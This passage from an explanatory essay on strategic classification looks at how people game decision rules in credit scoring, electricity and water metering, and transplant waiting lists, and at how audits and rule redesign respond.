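- The last has spent the savings that were meant for emergencies.

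The bureau records a balance of $200 for all four borrowers. The one who paid off the old debt from wages has improved, while the one who borrowed from a brother has gamed the score, because the debt still exists where the bureau can't see it. The one who spent the savings owes less but has nothing left for a bad month, like the person in Keswani and Celis's example who put an entire government payment towards a credit card.

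The person who paid a week early is the hardest to classify. Paying early counts as gaming because it changed nothing about their finances. But the earlier balance of $2,000 made them look like someone with a lasting debt, and $200 is more accurate. Like the widow who lent out her refrigerator, they corrected an error in how the rule assessed them.

Lenders also benefit to some extent because a low balance is harder for some people to stage than for others. A person who already has the money can easily pay early. Someone who really owes $2,000 has to find $1,800 first, and people in serious difficulty are the least likely to have a relative who can lend it. The recorded balance can therefore remain useful, as in the Kenyan simulation, where the people the rule was meant to identify found gaming easy.

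Another common way to look less indebted is to open more cards, because the same debt then uses a smaller share of the total limit. *Building Credit Histories* (2025) found that existing lenders typically raise a borrower's limit after the borrower opens another card, especially if the borrower is new to credit. The paper suggests that lenders see another company's approval as a good sign about the borrower. That sign would be less reliable if many people opened cards just to influence their other lenders.

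### Showing people their scores

Telling people about their score could encourage either kind of change. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman tested this in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. The lender sent a randomly chosen group messages saying they could look up their FICO score. This group made fewer late payments than the other borrowers, and their scores rose slightly. The effects lasted beyond the year the messages went out.

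The drop in late payments is improvement, since lenders want to predict whether borrowers will pay on time. In a survey, borrowers who had received the messages were also less likely to overestimate their scores. Some had apparently thought they were doing fine, and paid more promptly because their score was disappointing. However, the experiment gave people a score and general information, with no loan that depended on reaching a particular threshold. An applicant who needs five more points by next week to get a cheaper mortgage has much more reason to manipulate a reported balance, and much less time to build a record of paying on time.

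The idea that a visible record encourages repayment is older than credit scores. In the 1920s, some shops found that customers paid faster after the shops advertised that they had joined a credit bureau, according to a history of the bureaus cited by Gibbs and colleagues.

### Scores that use two years of balances

Newer scores make a staged balance less useful by using balances from many months. The main ones are FICO 10T, which Fair Isaac announced in 2020, and VantageScore 4.0, which a company owned by the three bureaus introduced in 2017. Both use about two years of a person's balances and payments, so they can distinguish someone who clears the card every month from someone whose debt keeps growing, even if both have the same balance today.

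Averaging balances over 24 months makes a low balance harder to stage. In a simplified example, a borrower with a $5,000 limit owes $4,000 every month for two years, then shows a balance of $500 for one month. The share of the limit in use falls from 80 to 10 per cent if a score uses only the latest month, but the 24-month average falls only to 77 per cent. The borrower would have to keep the balance at $500 for a year to bring the average down to 45 per cent, and someone who can do that with their own money has actually reduced their debt.

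After one month, a person who has paid off the $4,000 for good has the same record as one who borrowed the money from a brother, so an average rewards both slowly. A score that gave more credit for a recent drop in the balance would help the honest borrower sooner, but it would also reward staged payoffs more. Real scores are more complicated than an average but involve the same trade-off. People who always pay their cards in full benefit straight away, because their two-year record already distinguishes them from people with lasting debts.

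Balance histories offer less protection against piggybacking. An authorised user's file shows the card's whole history, so someone who joins a well-managed account can acquire its good record as well as its age. The designer of a credit score would still have to decide how much weight to give someone else's history.

The change matters most for mortgages, where a small difference in the interest rate can cost a borrower thousands of dollars. Most American mortgages pass through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy loans from lenders and that long required older FICO versions. Their federal regulator approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022, but did not announce until July 2025 that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies. Replacing a score takes time because lenders, mortgage insurers and investors all base their prices on the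 old one. Until a lender switches, a borrower's balance on a single day can still affect the rate on a 30-year loan.

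## Electricity and water meters

Many decisions about electricity and water depend on a single meter reading. In the simplest case, the reading sets a bill. Many governments also use it to decide which households get a subsidised price, because households that use little electricity tend to be poor. Where farmers each have a yearly share of a river's water, meters on their pumps record how much they have taken.

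Customers who want a better result can falsify a meter reading, which is misreporting and usually a crime. They can also keep the readings accurate but change their setup to suit the rule, for instance by installing a second meter so that each reading stays below a limit.

### Free units in Punjab

Since July 2022 the Indian state of Punjab has given households 300 free units of electricity a month (a unit is one kilowatt-hour). Bills cover two months, so the limit on each bill is 600 units. According to The Pioneer's *How Punjab's 300-unit free electricity scheme actually works* (2026), a household that goes over the limit by one unit pays for every unit it used. For a home with a connected load of 2 to 7 kilowatts, the price since April 2026 has been Rs 4.25 per unit up to the limit and Rs 7.05 per unit above it.

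A household that uses 600 units therefore pays nothing, and one that uses 601 pays Rs 2,557 (600 × 4.25 + 7.05), or roughly $30. The table leaves out taxes and fixed charges.

| Units in two months | One meter | One meter, paying only for the excess | Two meters, half the units on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 601 | Rs 2,557 | Rs 7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Rs 5,370 | Rs 2,820 | 0 |
| 1,200 | Rs 6,780 | Rs 4,230 | 0 |

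The third column shows a gentler rule. According to The Tribune, a newspaper in northern India, households below the poverty line or from historically disadvantaged castes paid only for units above the limit, plus fixed charges, when the scheme began. This rule removes the jump in the bill at 601 units, but a household that uses 1,000 units can still save Rs 2,820 on each bill by getting a second meter.

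Punjab had no rule against two electricity connections in one house. By 3 July 2022, two days after the state's free-electricity scheme began, its power company had received more than 50,000 applications for new connections. Aman Sood reported in the Tribune that most applicants already had one. Ruchika Khanna, also of the Tribune, found that new home connections rose from 220,000 in the first nine months of 2021 to 295,000 in the same months of 2022. Applicants said that their family had divided or had partitioned the house. Many had been using more than 600 units per bill, the limit for free electricity.

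In October 2023 an official told Sood that some houses had more than three meters and no bill, and that the extra connections were adding over Rs 1.25 billion a month to the subsidy. This estimate looks high. At 2026 prices, about 465,000 households would have to split a 1,000-unit bill to cost that much, and each would turn one paying connection into two free ones. In the winter of 2023–24, The Tribune reported that the number of zero bills had grown by only 289,000 in a year, and attributed part of the growth to people using less air conditioning. Some households do split their connections, but nobody seems to have measured the practice well.

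The limit applies to each connection, however many people share it. A couple who use 590 units pay nothing, while ten relatives under one roof who use 700 units owe Rs 3,255. If the relatives split their supply between two meters, they offset this flaw in the rule, but the power company would have trouble telling them apart from a couple who run several air conditioners and have put a second meter in a cousin's name.

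In Pakistan, electricity customers who use less than 200 units a month can get a lower "protected" price. In 2023 the power regulator, NEPRA, proposed that larger homes with several meters should either combine them or prove that they contained separate households. The proof would include documents dividing the property, an affidavit, and a separate entrance, kitchen and circuits. Two brothers whose families share a kitchen would fail this test even if they kept their money apart, while a rich household could afford to build a second kitchen. In 2025 the Pakistan Observer reported that the use of multiple meters was still growing and that the authorities planned a crackdown.

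### Staying below the limit by using less

A household can also keep its bill down by switching things off, but only if it knows how much it has used. In 2015 Delhi's government halved the energy charges of homes that used up to 400 units a month. Crossing that limit raised the total bill by about 42 per cent on average. VoxDev's *Escaping the subsidy-quality trap in India's retail electricity market* (2021) describes a study of about 79 million Delhi bills, which found no bunching below the limit. Customers who faced the higher price cut their use by only about 1 per cent and temporarily let their unpaid bills grow. The researchers were not surprised, because people can hardly follow their running total on a traditional meter.

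In Bhutan, where the government made the first 100 units a month free in rural areas, Dendup and Toyama (2023) did find notable bunching at 100 units. A household with a few lights and a rice cooker may find 100 units easier to track than a Delhi household finds 400. A second meter requires no such tracking, so a lack of bunching in Punjab's bills would be poor evidence that people were not responding to the limit.

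A household that turns off its air conditioner for the last week of the billing period does use less power. This counts as improvement if the government wants to save electricity, but as gaming if it uses the meter reading as a proxy for poverty.

Punjab's rule does not serve either aim well. A home that would normally use 400 units can use another 200 for free. An association of power engineers reports that household load has risen by more than 40 per cent since the scheme began, and blames this for part of the growth in peak demand (Bajwa, 2026, *Punjab's free power scheme pushes domestic electricity load up over 40%*). Hotter summers or higher incomes may explain some of the rise. The limit also excludes few households. The state's power minister said in March 2026 that more than 90 per cent benefit (NewsDrum, 2026).

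A sharp limit also makes small errors expensive for honest customers. During a meter readers' strike in 2026, the power company sent provisional bills that put 63,702 customers at risk of losing their free units. Outlook Business reported that the government promised that no eligible family would lose its free units because of such a bill, and that it would resolve genuine complaints about inflated bills within two weeks.

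### Theft, subsidy and rationed supply

Every utility loses some electricity as heat in its wires. Engineers call the remaining losses *non-technical losses*, a term that covers both theft and faulty meters. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017) puts these losses at up to 40 per cent of the electricity distributed in emerging countries.

In *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (2020), Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues use World Bank data to calculate that 22.8 per cent of power goes unbilled in low-income countries, 16.2 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, 9.6 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 6.1 per cent in high-income countries. Unavoidable losses in the wires account for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of power. The technology is much the same everywhere, so Burgess and colleagues conclude that the gap must have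 social or institutional causes. The gap is larger than the amount of theft, however, because it also includes power used by customers whom the utility fails to bill.

They argue that theft, subsidy and blackouts sustain one another. Where people regard electricity as a right, governments set prices below cost and tolerate theft and unpaid bills. The utility loses money on every unit, and because it is not allowed to close, it limits its losses by switching off the supply for part of the day. It cannot easily cut off one house at a time, so people who pay get the same poor service as people who don't, which gives everyone less reason to pay.

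By their figures, utilities in Bihar, a large and poor Indian state, paid about $6.80 for every 100 units of electricity in 2018–19. Around 10 of those units were lost in the wires, and illegal connections took another 20. Customers were billed for the remaining 70 and paid for about 60, which brought in about $2.30 at the household price of 3.8 cents a unit. Subsidies added $3.50 if the state paid them in full and on time. The utilities therefore lost at least $1 on every 100 units, before paying for poles, wires or staff.

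Burgess and colleagues also studied 172 *feeders*, the local lines that each serve about 2,500 customers, in villages and small towns. Customers got electricity for about 17 hours a day on average and paid for 38 per cent of what they received. Areas that paid in full got slightly less power than areas that paid nothing. In a survey of 7,071 households, 78 per cent thought a penalty for an illegal connection was unlikely, and 74 per cent thought so for meter tampering.

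A lack of power stations did not cause the blackouts, since India's coal plants were running at only 55 per cent of capacity in 2018. Poverty does not seem to be the main reason for unpaid bills either, because poor households in Bihar spent about three times as much on mobile phones as on electricity. But evidence from a single period can't show where the cycle began. People may stop paying because the service is bad, without holding any view about rights.

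The Bihar records also show that better meters alone would solve little of the problem. A large part of the loss came from registered customers who did not pay their bills and so had no need to falsify anything. Households that used over 100 units a month owed more than half of the unpaid money, and the heaviest users paid no more reliably than the lightest.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Utilities send inspectors to look for falsified readings and illegal connections. How often they need to check depends partly on the penalty, but they can never visit everyone, so many use a machine-learning model trained on past inspections to choose whom to visit. Each inspection record contains details such as the customer's location, type and monthly consumption, along with what the inspector found. The model ranks all customers by how likely a visit is to uncover a violation.

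Past inspections are a problematic source of training data because nobody chose them at random. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey, warned that earlier inspections had concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* found a similar concentration on certain classes of customer. The mix of customers in the training records therefore differs from the mix to which the utility applies the model, a problem statisticians call *covariate shift*.

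*Impact of Biases in Big Data* (2018) gives the example of a utility that has carried out most of its inspections in one small city. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the utility has inspected 1,000 customers whose consumption suddenly fell, 900 in the small city and 100 in a large one. Theft caused half of the falls in the small city but only a tenth in the large one, because people there move house more often and leave flats empty. The inspections therefore found 460 cases of theft, and a model that ignores location will treat a sudden fall as a 46 per cent chance of theft.

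But suppose that 90 per cent of all customers with a sudden fall live in the large city. The true share of thefts among them would be 14 per cent. If the utility inspects 1,000 of these customers, it will find about 140 thefts instead of the 460 it expected, and its inspectors will question about 860 honest households.

The standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of customer that inspectors rarely visited. In this example, each record from the small city counts as one-ninth of a record and each record from the large city counts as nine. The 450 thefts in the small city become 50 and the 10 in the large city become 90, which gives the correct total of 140 in 1,000. The method needs an estimate of how likely each customer was to be inspected, which the 2016 survey suggested calculating from a statistical model of where past inspections took place.

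A utility can also check how biased its records are by training a second model to distinguish inspected customers from the rest. If that model does no better than guessing, the inspected customers are representative on the features it used. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* measures this bias with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (2018), by the same group, reports that reducing bias, especially in location, improved detection of irregular customers.

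Weighted estimates can still be unreliable. In the example, the estimate for the whole large city depends on ten discovered thefts, so a few more or fewer would change it a great deal. Weighting also can't correct for a neighbourhood that no inspector has visited, because there are no records to weight.

The problem also grows if the utility retrains the model only on inspections the model recommended. The utility then learns nothing about the customers it didn't suspect, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Sending a small share of inspectors to random addresses would supply the missing records, though it would also mean more visits to honest homes. It would also catch some people who had learned which patterns of use attract an inspector and avoided them.

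### Cutting the supply of a whole area

A utility that cannot identify who is stealing electricity can still measure how much power it sends down a line and how much money it collects from the customers on it. Some utilities therefore reward or punish everyone on the line together. Burgess and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Pakistan was allowing its utilities to cut off the areas with the worst losses, and Karachi has adopted similar rules.

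The same group tested a policy of this kind in Bihar between late 2014 and early 2018 (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2023, *Electricity Supply and Economic Growth*). They randomly assigned some feeders to a schedule under which areas that paid a larger share of their bills got more hours of supply. The best payers could get up to 12 more hours a day than the worst. The other feeders got the average supply whatever they paid. The utilities announced the scheme with posters, street plays and public meetings.

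The schedule produced no statistically significant increase in revenue, partly because the utilities hardly followed it. When the rule called for one more hour of supply, customers got about 0.2 hours more on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a strictly enforced schedule would achieve.

Even a strict schedule would give each household very little reason to pay. Suppose hours of supply rose in a straight line with the share of bills paid, from the worst area to the best, and all 2,500 customers on a feeder owed the same amount. One household that started paying would raise the area's share by 0.04 percentage points and give everyone there about 17 more seconds of electricity a day. If it instead moved from an area where 40 per cent of bills were paid to one where 90 per cent were, it would gain six hours a day without paying anything.

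Households that already pay suffer most, because they can't make their neighbours pay. Businesses lose too, and in the Bihar study an extra hour of supply was associated with about 80 rupees more profit for a small firm, though some of this may reflect other advantages of well-supplied areas, such as better roads.

South Africa's state power company, Eskom, justifies its area cuts differently. Since 2020 it has switched off some neighbourhoods during the morning and evening peaks because, it says, illegal connections there overload the transformers. It calls this *load reduction*, as distinct from *load shedding*, the national cuts it imposes when it cannot generate enough power. A burnt-out transformer can leave a whole neighbourhood without electricity for weeks, so a few hours of cuts can be better even for customers who pay. But those customers still lose power when they most need it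 for cooking and heating. In 2025 Eskom announced that it intended to end load reduction by 2027, largely by installing smart meters.

Smart meters let a utility cut off a single customer or require payment in advance, so it no longer has to punish a whole street. Burgess and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how well the meters work where theft is common, and that even the best meter does not stop someone from illegally connecting to the line. Employees can also undermine the meters, since some customers bribe bill collectors instead of paying for their power. Only 12 per cent of the households surveyed in Bihar thought a penalty for bribing an official was likely. Burgess and colleagues were therefore testing whether collectors bring in more money when they keep a share of it.

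### Water in the Murray-Darling Basin

Farmers in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, which covers about a seventh of the country, need licences to pump water from the rivers. Each licence gives its holder a share of the water, and in much of the basin the state government sets how much of that share holders may use, based on how much water is available. A farmer with a licence for 1,000 megalitres may take 600 when the allocation is 60 per cent. On some northern rivers, farmers may pump only when the flow is above a set level. When a false meter reading hides illegal pumping, less water reaches farms, towns and wetlands downstream.

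In July 2017 *Four Corners*, a programme on the public broadcaster ABC, reported allegations that some irrigators in northern New South Wales had taken water they were not entitled to and tampered with meters. The state government asked Ken Matthews, a former head of the National Water Commission, to investigate. Matthews found that the state's enforcement of its water rules had been ineffectual and its metering was not good enough.

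New South Wales then created the Natural Resources Access Regulator, which began work in 2018 with an independent board. Officials who worked with irrigators on water policy no longer decided whom to prosecute. Rules introduced the same year require larger users to install meters that meet a national standard, and many of those who pump from rivers must connect their meters to equipment that reports the readings remotely. In 2021 the federal government added an Inspector-General of Water Compliance for the whole basin.

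Remote reporting makes it harder to alter a reading afterwards, but it does not show whether the meter measured all the water. The regulator checks this with satellite images, which show how much land each farm has irrigated. Suppose a crop needs 8 megalitres of irrigation per hectare and the images show 500 green hectares in a dry season. The farm must have used about 4,000 megalitres. If its meters recorded only 1,500, the regulator has a reason to visit. The gap does not prove theft, because the farmer may have used rainwater stored in a private dam or pumped groundwater under another licence.

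This check depends on evidence that the farmer does not supply, and it directs suspicion at one farm instead of a whole valley. Honest irrigators also have to buy and maintain the equipment, and New South Wales has extended some of its deadlines for installing it. The method suits a river with a limited number of large users, each taking water worth far more than a meter. In Bihar, by contrast, a household that uses 50 units of electricity a month owes about $1.90, which is probably less than the cost of sending an inspector.

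## Transplant waiting lists and the doctors who report for patients

The most important input to a transplant waiting list is how sick each patient is, and the doctors who report it are trying to get their patients organs. Colombian officials who lowered poverty scores probably hoped for votes in return, but a doctor can game a waiting list solely out of duty to a patient. When that happens, the patient bears the risk of any extra treatment and someone else waits longer.

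### Livers and intensive care

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which works under federal oversight, sets the American rules for allocating organs. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care came ahead of everyone else waiting for a liver in their area. Within each group, the order depended on a coarse score of clinical signs and on time waited, according to *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010). About 6,000 people a year received a liver, and about 2,500 died waiting.

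Federal and state authorities alleged that in the 1990s three Chicago hospitals falsely reported patients as critically ill to move them up the waiting list. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties, according to OPTN's ethics paper *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018). The Chicago Tribune reported that some patients supposedly in intensive care at one hospital spent weekends at home, and that another was at a restaurant when a liver became available.

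On 1 March 2002 the network began ranking patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score based on three blood tests:

*MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43*

Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A higher score means a greater risk of dying without a transplant. Being in intensive care no longer counted toward a patient's priority.

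Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker, with a MELD score of 20.0, up from 18.3. If doctors had used intensive care only for medical reasons, the new rule should have made little difference to who was there.

Most of the fall happened where hospitals competed. The country had 50 areas, and transplant centres in each had first claim on livers donated there. Twenty-three of the areas had only one centre.

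| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those patients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of those patients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the change, centres with local rivals were putting healthier patients in intensive care. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of recipients who came from intensive care.

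A centre with no local rival gains little by moving one of its own patients ahead of another. But suppose two centres compete for the same livers, and each has one patient, with scores of 30 and 26. If only the second centre moves its patient into intensive care, that healthier patient gets the next liver. The first centre therefore has a strong reason to do the same, and if it does, the sicker patient is back in front. The order is then the same as if neither centre had gamed the rule, but two patients occupy intensive-care beds they don't need.

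Snyder's results fit this account. If gaming had sent livers to healthier patients, recipients should have become sicker after the reform, especially where several centres competed. They became at most slightly sicker. The data rule out an increase of more than about 0.66 MELD points per additional centre, which Snyder equates to a 0.3 per cent change in the chance of surviving a year. The average could still hide losses for some patients, such as those whose centre refused to game the system. Snyder also cautions that the number of centres may not itself have caused the gaming, since areas with many centres may differ in other ways.

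### False dialysis in Germany

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than bed assignments, but hospitals still have to report the results. Germany adopted MELD for livers in 2006. Because dialysis cleans the blood and so hides kidney failure, a patient who has had it at least twice in the past week is scored as if creatinine were 4.0.

A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a normal creatinine of 1 has a MELD score of 15. If the hospital falsely reports dialysis, the score rises to 28. Ritschl reports in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* that the median score at transplant in Germany rose from 17 to 28 between the introduction of MELD and 2015, so one false entry could greatly improve a patient's chances of a transplant.

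In the summer of 2012 it became public that doctors at Göttingen's university hospital had reported dialysis that never took place. A joint commission of the German Medical Association, the hospitals and the health insurers then audited all 24 liver programmes. In 2013 it reported serious breaches at four of them, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster.

Prosecutors charged a former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with attempted manslaughter, arguing that moving some patients up the waiting list could have killed others. The regional court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. False reporting to the waiting list was not itself a crime at the time, and the courts did not find that the surgeon had intended anyone's death. Homicide law is poorly suited to this kind of harm because a false report moves many patients down the list,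 and it is rarely possible to identify who died as a result.

Since August 2013, it has been a crime in Germany to knowingly report false patient data to favour someone on the list, punishable by up to two years in prison. A conference of doctors from several specialties now decides on listings, and auditors regularly visit every programme, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. These controls don't require proof of what happened to the patients who were passed over.

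Trust was harder to repair. Ritschl reports that Germany had about 14 organ donors per million people each year from 2006 to 2011, but only 10.4 in 2015. In a country of about 81 million, that is roughly 290 fewer donors a year. OPTN's ethics paper attributes a fall of 20 to 40 per cent to the scandal. Other causes may have contributed, but if a third of the decline came from lost trust, the scandal meant about 100 fewer donors a year, many of whom could have given several organs. Gaming a transplant list can therefore reduce the number of organs available as well as change who gets them, unlike in the earlier model, where people compete for a fixed number of places.

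The scandal led to calls to close some of the 24 programmes, mainly on the grounds that larger ones get better results (*Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers*). Snyder's findings suggest that closures might also reduce competition for the same organs. But patients would have to travel further, and large centres can falsify records too.

### Balloon pumps and the 2018 heart rules

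American rules for allocating donor hearts rank adults largely by the treatment they are receiving, which their doctors choose. The rules use treatment as a proxy for urgency, on the assumption that sicker patients get more intensive treatment.

Before October 2018, the heart transplant waiting list had three tiers, and most patients were in the highest. OPTN's ethics paper says the top tier was meant for people expected to live less than a week, but some stayed in it for 6 to 12 months. Doctors also used a risky heart catheter more often after it began to earn patients priority.

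The new system has six tiers, called statuses. Status 2 includes patients with an *intra-aortic balloon pump*, a catheter whose balloon inflates and deflates in the main artery to help the heart push blood. Doctors can insert one fairly easily and cheaply. During consultation in 2016, critics warned that centres would use the pump to gain priority. The heart committee tightened the criteria but kept the pump in status 2, because patients with pumps were then dying on the waiting list about as often as others in that status (Carmack 2023, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*).

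As the critics had predicted, balloon pump use rose after the change gave pump patients priority, from 13 per cent of patients at the time of transplant to nearly 40 per cent. By 2021 the death rate of pump patients on the list looked more like that of status 3 patients. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The pump had indicated urgency because doctors mostly reserved it for urgent patients, and they stopped doing so once it gave patients priority.

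Doctors also implanted significantly fewer long-term heart pumps, known as durable LVADs, after stable patients with these pumps dropped to the lower-priority status 4. The network has since approved a rule that raises these patients to status 3 after six years and status 2 after eight, which many patients and programmes consider too long a wait, according to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*.

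Waiting list outcomes still improved after the change. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients before and after it, leaving out those on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Their time on the list fell from 71 to 19 days and the share who died waiting fell from 19 to 7 per cent, while three-year survival after transplant stayed about the same (86 and 85 per cent). Part of the fall in deaths may have come from doctors putting pumps in less sick patients, who then joined the high-urgency group and lowered its death rate without anyone becoming safer.

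### Is choosing the pump gaming?

A patient listed with a balloon pump really has one, so the record is accurate. OPTN's ethics paper counts a treatment as manipulation only if it isn't medically required and doctors use it "for the sole purpose" of raising priority. Few decisions are that clear, because for many patients either a pump or *inotropes*, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, would be defensible. If the pump would also get the patient a heart weeks sooner, a doctor can sincerely choose it for the patient's good.

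A better test is whether the doctor would have chosen the pump if it earned no priority. If not, the choice is gaming, because the patient is no closer to death than before. But nobody can apply this test to a single patient's file. The national rise from 13 to nearly 40 per cent shows that priority changed many decisions, but not which ones.

The ethical objection is that the list is "functionally a zero-sum rationing process", a phrase the ethics paper quotes from the physician Matthew Movsesian. Each heart that goes to a doctor's own patient is one that another patient, whom the doctor will never meet, doesn't get.

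Giving a heart to one patient always means passing over another, so the objection has force only if the patient who was passed over had the stronger claim, which is not always the case. People with stiff heart muscle or heart defects from birth often get little benefit from the devices that earn priority. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most of them joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in the more urgent status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently through balloon pumps instead of the exceptions designed for them. Some of these pumps may have corrected a ranking that was too low for the patient.

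If one doctor refuses to game the list while other centres carry on, the order stays wrong, and the refusal mostly disadvantages that doctor's own patients. This is a good explanation of why gaming spreads, but when every centre escalates treatment, patients take on extra risks for no overall gain.

The ethics paper rejects escalating treatment just to raise a patient's priority, but it doesn't expect doctors to weigh strangers against their own patients. It makes the network responsible for writing rules based on objective criteria. That seems right, because a doctor who doesn't game the list puts their own patient at a disadvantage, whereas a rule also binds the other centres.

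### Trying the drugs first

In December 2023 the network's board approved a stricter rule for status 2. Before using a balloon pump or a similar device inserted through a blood vessel, doctors must show that inotropes failed to stabilise the patient. To keep the status, they must show that the patient could not come off the device while receiving the drugs. Emergencies are exempt. The rule did not take effect until September 2025 because federal approval of the new data forms took so long (OPTN (2025)).

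The committee had considered moving the balloon pump to status 3, but for some patients it is the best treatment. It extended the rule to similar devices so that centres would not switch to those. It left out devices that require major surgery, judging that nobody would put a patient through the risk of such an operation just to gain priority.

Carmack reports that between 65 and 83 per cent of the 2,206 balloon-pump listings from the first three years would have failed the new test. In practice, the test will probably exclude a smaller share, because those listings were made before doctors had to try inotropes first. A doctor who wants status 2 for a patient can now give the drugs and report that they weren't enough. The committee also expected more requests for exceptions, at least at first.

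### Exceptions that take effect before anyone reviews them

A centre can request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a status but whose case seems just as urgent. The patient moves up immediately, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards.

Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied adults who joined the heart transplant waiting list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centres requested exceptions for 11,508 of 30,369 patients, and the boards approved 96.9 per cent of the requests. A typical request took three days to reach the board. By then 3,007 patients, more than a quarter of those with requests, had received a new heart. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of them.

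Ahn and colleagues had the full ranking of candidates for 163 of these 174 hearts, and they estimate that the exceptions bypassed 11,374 places in the queue, about 70 per heart. This total exaggerates the harm, because each heart could have gone to only one of the people passed over. The approved requests matter more because there are so many of them. An approval rate of 97 per cent could mean that most requests are good or that the board checks very little.

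The evidence is mixed on whether patients with exceptions are as sick as those who meet the standard criteria. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution among status 1 and 2*, scored patients on a 50-point scale of their risk of dying without a transplant. In status 2, 41 per cent of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19 per cent of those who met the standard criteria. In status 1 the figures were 33 and 2 per cent. Most patients with exceptions in both statuses still scored 40 or more, and in statuses 3 and 4 they tended to be sicker than patients who met the standard criteria. The score is also an imperfect predictor of death. Among high-priority patients with exceptions, its ability to separate those who died from those who did not was 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

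*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* used actual deaths on the waiting list and was less critical of exceptions. Patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 died less often than others in the same status, but much more often than patients in lower ones, so no other status would have suited them better. This supports the exceptions as a group, though the group may still include both very urgent patients and others who should have waited.

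In September 2025 the heart committee decided to work on replacing the regional boards with a national one and on reviewing requests before patients move up. Advance review would stop centres from getting a heart through a request that later fails, but would also delay patients whose need is real. In Ahn and colleagues' data, 124 patients died or became too ill for a transplant while their requests were on the way to the board, even though they already had the higher status. A national board would need to answer the most urgent requests within hours, and the current boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month.

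The plan was still on the agenda of OPTN's Heart Transplantation Committee in December 2025, and in June 2026 Ahn and colleagues were still calling for review in advance. In July 2025, at the federal government's direction, the network paused a larger reform that would replace the six statuses with a continuous points scale. Several committee members feared the pause would endanger patients.

A points scale could use the risk score that Fatma and colleagues tested. Zhang, Narang and colleagues proposed it in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (2024) because the present statuses are "susceptible to manipulation". It relies mainly on blood tests and gives no points for a balloon pump. When the heart committee considered the score in March 2024, some members doubted how well it would work in practice, partly because implanted pumps themselves change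 blood test results (CDRG).

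## Audits and penalties: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

German auditors now visit every liver transplant programme, and the water regulator in New South Wales compares pump readings with satellite images. Both are *audits*, which check inputs against independent evidence in some or all cases. The basic model of strategic classification has no audits, so its decision-maker can respond to gaming only by changing the rule.

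The model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also lets the decision-maker check inputs and punish the people it catches. Someone who falls short of a threshold can reach it by really improving or by faking an input. If faking costs *c*, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and being caught leaves a person *Δ* worse off than being accepted, the average cost of faking is *c + pΔ*. The person fakes only if this is lower than both the cost of honest improvement and the value of acceptance.

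In one example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they say they own. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted.

| Way to reach the threshold | No checks | 5% caught | 20% caught | 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn a higher income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
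| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Invent assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the lender catches 5 per cent of false reports, the applicant invents assets because that is the cheapest option. At 40 per cent, the applicant earns the credential instead. A rate of 20 per cent would be just enough, because inventing assets would then cost as much as the credential.

The lender has to check every input that applicants can easily fake. If it checked assets 40 per cent of the time and ignored income, the applicant would overstate their income at a cost of 0.3. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that dividing a fixed number of checks among inputs is NP-hard when people have several overlapping ways to cheat. The problem is no longer NP-hard if the agency cares only about deterrence and can buy as many checks as it wants at a set price.

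Deterrence does not always lead to improvement. If every honest way to reach the threshold cost more than 1, an applicant deterred from faking would give up. People who are too well off for a poverty benefit are usually in this position, since their honest alternative to lying is to go without.

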